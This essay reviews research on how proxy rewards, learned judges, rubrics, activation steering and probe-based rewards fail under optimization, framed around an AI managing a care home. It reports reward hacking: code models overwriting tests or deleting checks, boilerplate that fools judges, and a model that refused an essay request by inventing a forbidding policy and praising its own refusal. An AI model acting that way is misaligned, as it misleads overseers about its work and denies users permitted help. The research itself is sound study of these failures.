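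The model's explanations started with a true score of 0.73. Training on the exact reward raised this to 0.87 on average. One written proxy rewarded the model for citing enough features to determine the decision. The model learned to cite about eight features when three would do, because citing nearly all of them is almost always enough. In two runs its true score fell to 0.67 and 0.64, while the proxy approached its maximum. A second written proxy, which rewarded the model for including relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones, led to a similar decline. With a language model as the judge, the true score also rose to 0.87.

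This result is encouraging for learned judges, but it comes from a single run of 150 steps, and the judge had a narrow job. It only had to read which features an explanation cited, and an exact formula calculated the rest, so the judge did not have to apply a general idea of what makes an explanation good. The harm from the first written proxy recurred in all ten runs of a replication with other software and models, but it was less than half as large.

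The direction of a proxy's errors seems to matter more than who made it. For the same amount of misranking, proxies that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as proxies that underrated them, though the ratio is very uncertain. This makes sense because an AI can exploit a proxy that overrates something bad, while a proxy that underrates something good only wastes some of the training. It would also explain why the programmed maths checks hold up so well, since nearly all their mistakes are rejections of right answers. The complaint count instead overrates bad care, because it gives a perfect score to a ward where the patients are sedated.

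Programmed tests fail badly when an AI can access the test itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models that write code have overwritten the tests, deleted the lines that check results, or ended the program before the checks ran. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system that passed all 47 tests in a suite by exploiting the suite. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The system also gamed a learned judge by surrounding every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge scored highly.

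How often models do this varies too much for a single rate to be meaningful. The earlier figures for frontier models, such as the one for impossible coding tasks, also don't measure how much worse the work became.

### Judges that reason

If larger judges resist optimization better, judges that think before they score might do better still. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of their gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, a much more capable model than the one used in 2022.

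When judges gave a score immediately, quality followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With larger judges, it generally peaked higher and fell later, but it always fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the gold scores kept rising until the end of training.

The researchers then read the responses from the best of these models. When a user asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a policy that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did much the same in more than 100 examples that they inspected. The trick still worked on the gold model after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a well-known benchmark, where the model beat the baseline in creative writing about 90% of the time.

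The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so this failure was fairly sudden and looks like improvement on a graph. A learned proxy can therefore produce a sharp change in behaviour like those in the traffic simulation, and the change may look like a success on the standard measurement.

Writing out its reasoning does not consistently make a judge harder to fool. In the maths experiments, verifiers that did this were generally easier to fool, perhaps because a misleading answer can influence the reasoning as well as the verdict.

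### Judges with a checklist

Developers can also combine the two kinds of proxy by having a learned judge apply a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics written by the gold model to their largest judge. The judge's agreement with the gold model rose from about 88 to 90 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the models trained against it still declined.

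Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes in applying a rubric from flaws in the rubric itself. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three frontier models check the judge's decisions. On medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric items that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, quality under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Quality under the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

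So with a better judge, quality fell later or, by that measure, not at all. But the rubrics missed some losses in quality. When frontier models judged by the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

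About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance as a likely cause of the fall in quality, because it is easy to list what an answer should include and hard to list every way it could mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also explains that because the items' points are added together, an answer that misses a critical item can make up the points with easy ones. For example, a resident's care plan could earn a high total for its menus, outings and paperwork despite listing the wrong drug.

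The stronger judge still roughly halved the decline in overall quality, which suggests that the judge's misreadings cause part of the decline and omissions from the written list cause the rest.

### Later, more gently or differently

Among learned proxies, the better ones usually fail later. This is the most consistent result, and it holds for the 2022 reward models, the maths judges, the judges that score immediately and the judges with rubrics. An important exception is the maths verifier that collapsed even though it did better on a fixed test than the version it came from, which did not collapse.

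Whether learned proxies fail later than written ones depends on the written one. In maths, an exact answer check outlasted learned judges, but a careless formula for scoring explanations failed before a learned judge did. The explanation result is probably more relevant to choosing between a complaint count and a fairly good learned judge of care, but it has less evidence behind it.

The evidence that richer proxies fail more gently is weak. Accuracy under the worst maths judge fell from 33% to 2%, and the models that learned to write gibberish or invent policies stopped being useful. The padded explanations that a written formula encouraged were only moderately worse than the originals. Learned and written proxies have each produced both slow declines and collapses.

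Written rewards and learned judges seem to fail differently. Written rewards tend to make a model overdo whatever they count, such as features cited or facts included. People can usually describe the result in a sentence and add a penalty for it, as Arunkumar and colleagues recommend for padding. Learned judges tend to reward outputs that fool them, whether with a plausible mistake, a stray symbol or a fake policy. That is more worrying for oversight because an output that fools one judge may also fool the next, including the one that developers rely on to detect the problem.

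These comparisons have several confounds. The tasks range from driving simulations to medical advice, and far more can go wrong in some than in others. The amount of optimization also varies, from 150 training steps in two of the experiments to 1,200 in another, and has no common scale. Even d doesn't allow comparisons between methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers much more distance than best-of-n for the same effect. Most of the recent experiments trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a frontier model might find weaknesses that these models did not.

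The most serious problem is the lack of an agreed measure of true value. Pan and colleagues wrote their own, and most of the others used a stronger language model, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) acknowledges "is not ground truth". Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge, so they could identify when a model began to exploit them. But planted biases may be easier or harder to exploit than the ones judges pick up in training.

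Every learned proxy in these experiments was a separate network that scored another model's work, and the model being trained had to find the scorer's weaknesses by trial and error. An AI that pursues its own concept of well-being would have no separate scorer to fool, and errors in that concept might cause harm sooner, later or not at all.

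## What happens when a model's own concept is the target

Nobody seems to have let an AI pursue its own concept of well-being and then measured how people fared. In the closest experiments, researchers find a concept inside a language model and optimize it. Some strengthen the concept's representation directly while the model writes, which is called steering. Others measure how strongly the concept is present and use that measurement as a reward in training.

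### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe a common way to find a concept in these numbers. Researchers collect texts that express the concept and texts that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is the concept's direction. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to its activations h:

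new h = h + αv

A larger α pushes harder toward the concept, and a negative α pushes away from it.

Real layers use thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for records of contented residents and (1, 2) for records of unhappy ones. The direction is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it once to an activation of (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which is typical of a contented resident. Adding it ten times gives (21, −8), which is unlike anything in the network's training. The direction also includes any other differences between the two sets of records. If the contented residents were mostly quiet, adding the direction would push the activation toward quietness as well as contentment.

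Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α in a simplified model and checked their predictions on eleven language models. As α rises, the concept's probability in the output mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The damage, measured by how much worse the model predicts ordinary text, at first grows with the square of α. If an α of 1 adds 0.01 to the prediction error, an α of 2 adds about 0.04. A small α can therefore strengthen the concept noticeably while doing little harm.

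With a very large α, v outweighs everything else in the activations, and the model makes the same predictions whatever the user asked. When the researchers pushed models toward joy with a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

### Where quality starts to fall

The best-known demonstration is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was online for 24 hours in 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that researchers had found a feature, a combination of neurons that became active when the model encountered a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. They then turned that feature up. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. These answers were fluent and would have passed a test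 of grammar.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the damage more systematically. It tested 29 features of the same model, mostly related to social bias and politics, varying the strength of the push from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

These units mean little outside that experiment, because each study scales its pushes differently. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open imitation of the bridge demonstration, gives a more general measure by comparing the push with the typical size of a layer's activations. The best push was about half that size, and only a narrow range worked across different prompts.

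In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy, and called these directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied a similar method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

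For most behaviours, the trait became stronger as steering increased, peaked at a low or moderate steering strength, and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell from the start. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 when the researchers told a model to adopt the behaviour. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with about 80. These averages presumably include many trials in which the steering was far too strong, so they understate what careful steering can do.

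In the reward-model experiments, the proxy's score kept rising while quality fell. Here the researchers kept strengthening the model's internal concept of a trait, and eventually even the trait itself became harder to see in the answers. Strengthening a concept inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will show more of that concept.

Steered text can also show a strong trait and remain fluent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes a steered passage that scored about 90 for evil and 88 for coherence. Researchers usually seek out this combination. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), for example, uses the steering strength that gave the most of a trait while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

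How researchers apply the steering also matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told a model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked. They then steered it toward honesty. In Llama-3.3-70B, this raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. When they instead told the model to be dismissive and steered it toward compassion, it scored 71 to 78 on compassion and 87 to 95 on coherence.

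The researchers compared a uniform push on every token with two selective methods, which leave a token alone if its activation is already on the honest side of a boundary. One selective method moves the remaining tokens' activations to a value typical of honest answers. All three methods restored honesty and compassion, but the uniform push reduced general ability the most and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

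This fits the idea that pushing a concept beyond its usual range causes the harm, and that a method that stays within that range can avoid much of it. A selective method is closer to Carlsmith's filter than to an AI whose goal is to maximize honesty.

### Side effects that ability tests miss

A steered model can pass tests of fluency and knowledge and still have changed in ways nobody intended. In Anthropic's 2024 tests, researchers raised a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, a range that hardly affected the model's MMLU score. The model's gender bias rose by 10% and its age bias by 13%. The researchers had labelled the feature from the texts that activated it, and they concluded that those texts don't reliably predict the effect of turning it up.

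Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found larger side effects. They studied persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One method subtracts the vector while the model writes. At the highest strength they tested, a coefficient of 3, this reduced the trait to below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except when Llama was steered away from hallucination, where it fell to 40%.

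The other way, preventative steering, adds the vector while developers train the model on data that would normally teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the model's weights. The developers remove the vector after training. This method left coherence and MMLU scores almost unchanged. But preventative steering with the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. In the smaller Qwen model, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 70%.

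That welcome side effect may have mostly undone damage from the training data, which seemed to make the models less likely to refuse. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, improving safety on some tests and worsening it on others. In Llama, the share of attacks that succeeded on one test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences like this one may be noise.

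In the care home, a direction labelled "resident well-being" could likewise affect how the AI treats consent or medication. The manager would not find this out by checking whether the AI still wrote clearly and answered medical questions correctly. This supports the concern that nobody can tell what a learned concept contains from its label. It also shows that researchers can detect such side effects when they think to test for them.

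### Internal features as rewards

Steering a model while it generates text has no effect once the steering stops. A reward based on an internal concept changes what the model learns, as preventative steering does, so its effects last. Researchers usually obtain such a reward with a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment, which trained Gemma-3-12B, a medium-sized model, to invent fewer facts in long answers. One set of probes flagged claims that were probably invented. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Other probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, scored its retractions and corrections. The reward also required the text to be legible and on topic.

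After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model writing more accurately by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 came from the corrections resolving the flagged claims. The same monitoring and inserted corrections cut the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit did not depend on training against the concept.

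The improvement does not seem to have lowered quality. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), unlike the summarizer that learned to leave out numbers. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by about a point or less, and its MMLU score fell by two points.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the number of candidate corrections to choose from when selecting with the probes. The success rate kept rising up to 256 candidates, the most they tried. With 256, choosing by the probes was nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing by the grades Gemma wrote when asked to judge the same corrections. This is some of the best evidence for the view that a learned concept holds up better than a chosen metric, because the model's internal concept was more useful than its stated judgment and did not fail as selection increased.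 But 256 candidates is mild pressure compared with the reward-model experiments, which included choices among tens of thousands.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both labelled the data used to train the probes and graded the final results, so the judge was not independent either. If Gemini consistently accepted some kind of false claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the final grades would not reveal it. The researchers checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk, and web search ties the grades to information outside the model. Prasad and colleagues still give stronger evidence for a drop in claims that Gemini marked as false than for a 58% drop in claims that were actually false.

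Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-1B. They had the model write five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic answers to each comment, and they trained the model on about 70% of these pairs to prefer the less toxic answer. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. It fell to 11% when a separate text classifier picked the pairs instead.

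The outside score's apparent win is weak evidence, because the classifier that produced it also labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers. The model trained on the classifier's choices was therefore tested by the same classifier. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference between 14% and 11% is three answers, from a single training run. Wehner and Fritz had not expected the probe to win, because toxicity is easy to recognize in text.

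Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, extended the approach to models with up to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish a concept a model expresses from one it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on gender. They penalized language models for relying on sycophancy when learning from preference data. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities, although changing only the data or the loss had failed. In reinforcement learning, a reward based on internal features suppressed reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and preserved honest performance.

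The distinction is useful for the care home, where the AI needs to know that a resident is quiet without treating this as evidence that she is content. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on bird photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, so the examples could not teach it to look at the bird instead. Adding a penalty for relying on the background solved the problem. A similar penalty might correct the AI's concept of well-being even if every contented resident in the records was quiet. But someone would first have to suspect that the AI was relying on quietness, just as they would have to suspect sedation before auditing for it.

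Some training of this kind also makes the internal signal unreliable.

Some internal features make poor targets. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model with features that corresponded to stages of its task and, in a small pilot, to success. Researchers used these features to choose among possible sequences of actions, without further training. The chosen sequences scored much higher on the internal reward, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, no better than when it chose at random. Without selection, it succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, but they illustrate how a feature can accompany success and still be useless for producing it.

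Byrnes, whose plan for a flourishing-loving AI depends on finding the right concept, is cautious about this approach. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a brain-like version of it as not a cure-all but worth more study.

### Pushing a concept and pursuing it

Steering differs from the disputed case. An AI that pursues well-being looks for actions that would lead to a world its concept rates highly. When a researcher turns up the AI's representation of well-being, the rating rises without the AI doing anything. Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge constantly, but it did not try to get more bridges built. Similarly, giving a nurse a drug that made every resident seem well to her would reveal little about how she would try to make them well.

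When a steered model starts producing nonsense, the cause is therefore unclear. Its concept of joy may be badly wrong in extreme cases, or the concept may be fine and the rest of the network may be unable to process such abnormal activations. A planning AI could search millions of care plans without its activations leaving their usual range. Steering could make learned concepts look more fragile than they are, but it could also miss errors that only a search for high-scoring plans would find.

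Rewards are closer to the disputed case because they select outputs that the concept rates highly. But the probe still scores outputs from outside the part of the system that chooses, especially when it reads a frozen copy of the model. A model can learn to write corrections that the probe scores highly without learning to aim for accuracy. Two cases come closest to planning with an internal concept: the choice among 256 corrections, which went well, and the robot's choice among action sequences, which went badly. Only the robot case involved acting in a simulated physical setting.

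The concepts are also much narrower than well-being. Someone can look up whether a model invented a date, and Herbster and colleagues wrote down in advance what an honest model would have to disclose, but nobody can look up how much company a resident should give up for an hour of privacy. A single direction may not capture well-being at all. Bas and Novak found that steering slightly outperformed instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which takes specific knowledge. A direction for well-being might likewise capture a warm tone more easily than what is good for a particular woman with arthritis and a difficult daughter.

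### Results that would favour one view

A more decisive experiment would use an AI that makes plans and carries them out in a detailed simulation. Researchers would first alter its concept of well-being and see whether its plans changed, to confirm that the concept guided them. They would then compare it with an otherwise identical AI that followed a metric a real manager might choose. Both AIs would consider ten plans, then a thousand, then a million. To judge the results, researchers would need a measure of the simulated residents' condition that had not been used to train the concept or choose the metric.

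The view that the learned case is worse would gain support if plans optimized for the concept began to harm residents sooner than plans optimized for the metric, or harmed them more. The support would be stronger still if auditors who studied both proxies beforehand predicted the metric's failures but not the concept's. The opposite view would gain support if plans optimized for the concept kept improving, or levelled off, well past the point where those optimized for the metric became harmful, and if the remaining mistakes were mostly small errors of emphasis.

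The experiment could also give a mixed result. In the staff-hours example, the liking for photographs did no harm until the budget was large. If the learned concept did better up to a million plans, researchers would still need to know how many plans the AI would consider when running a real care home.
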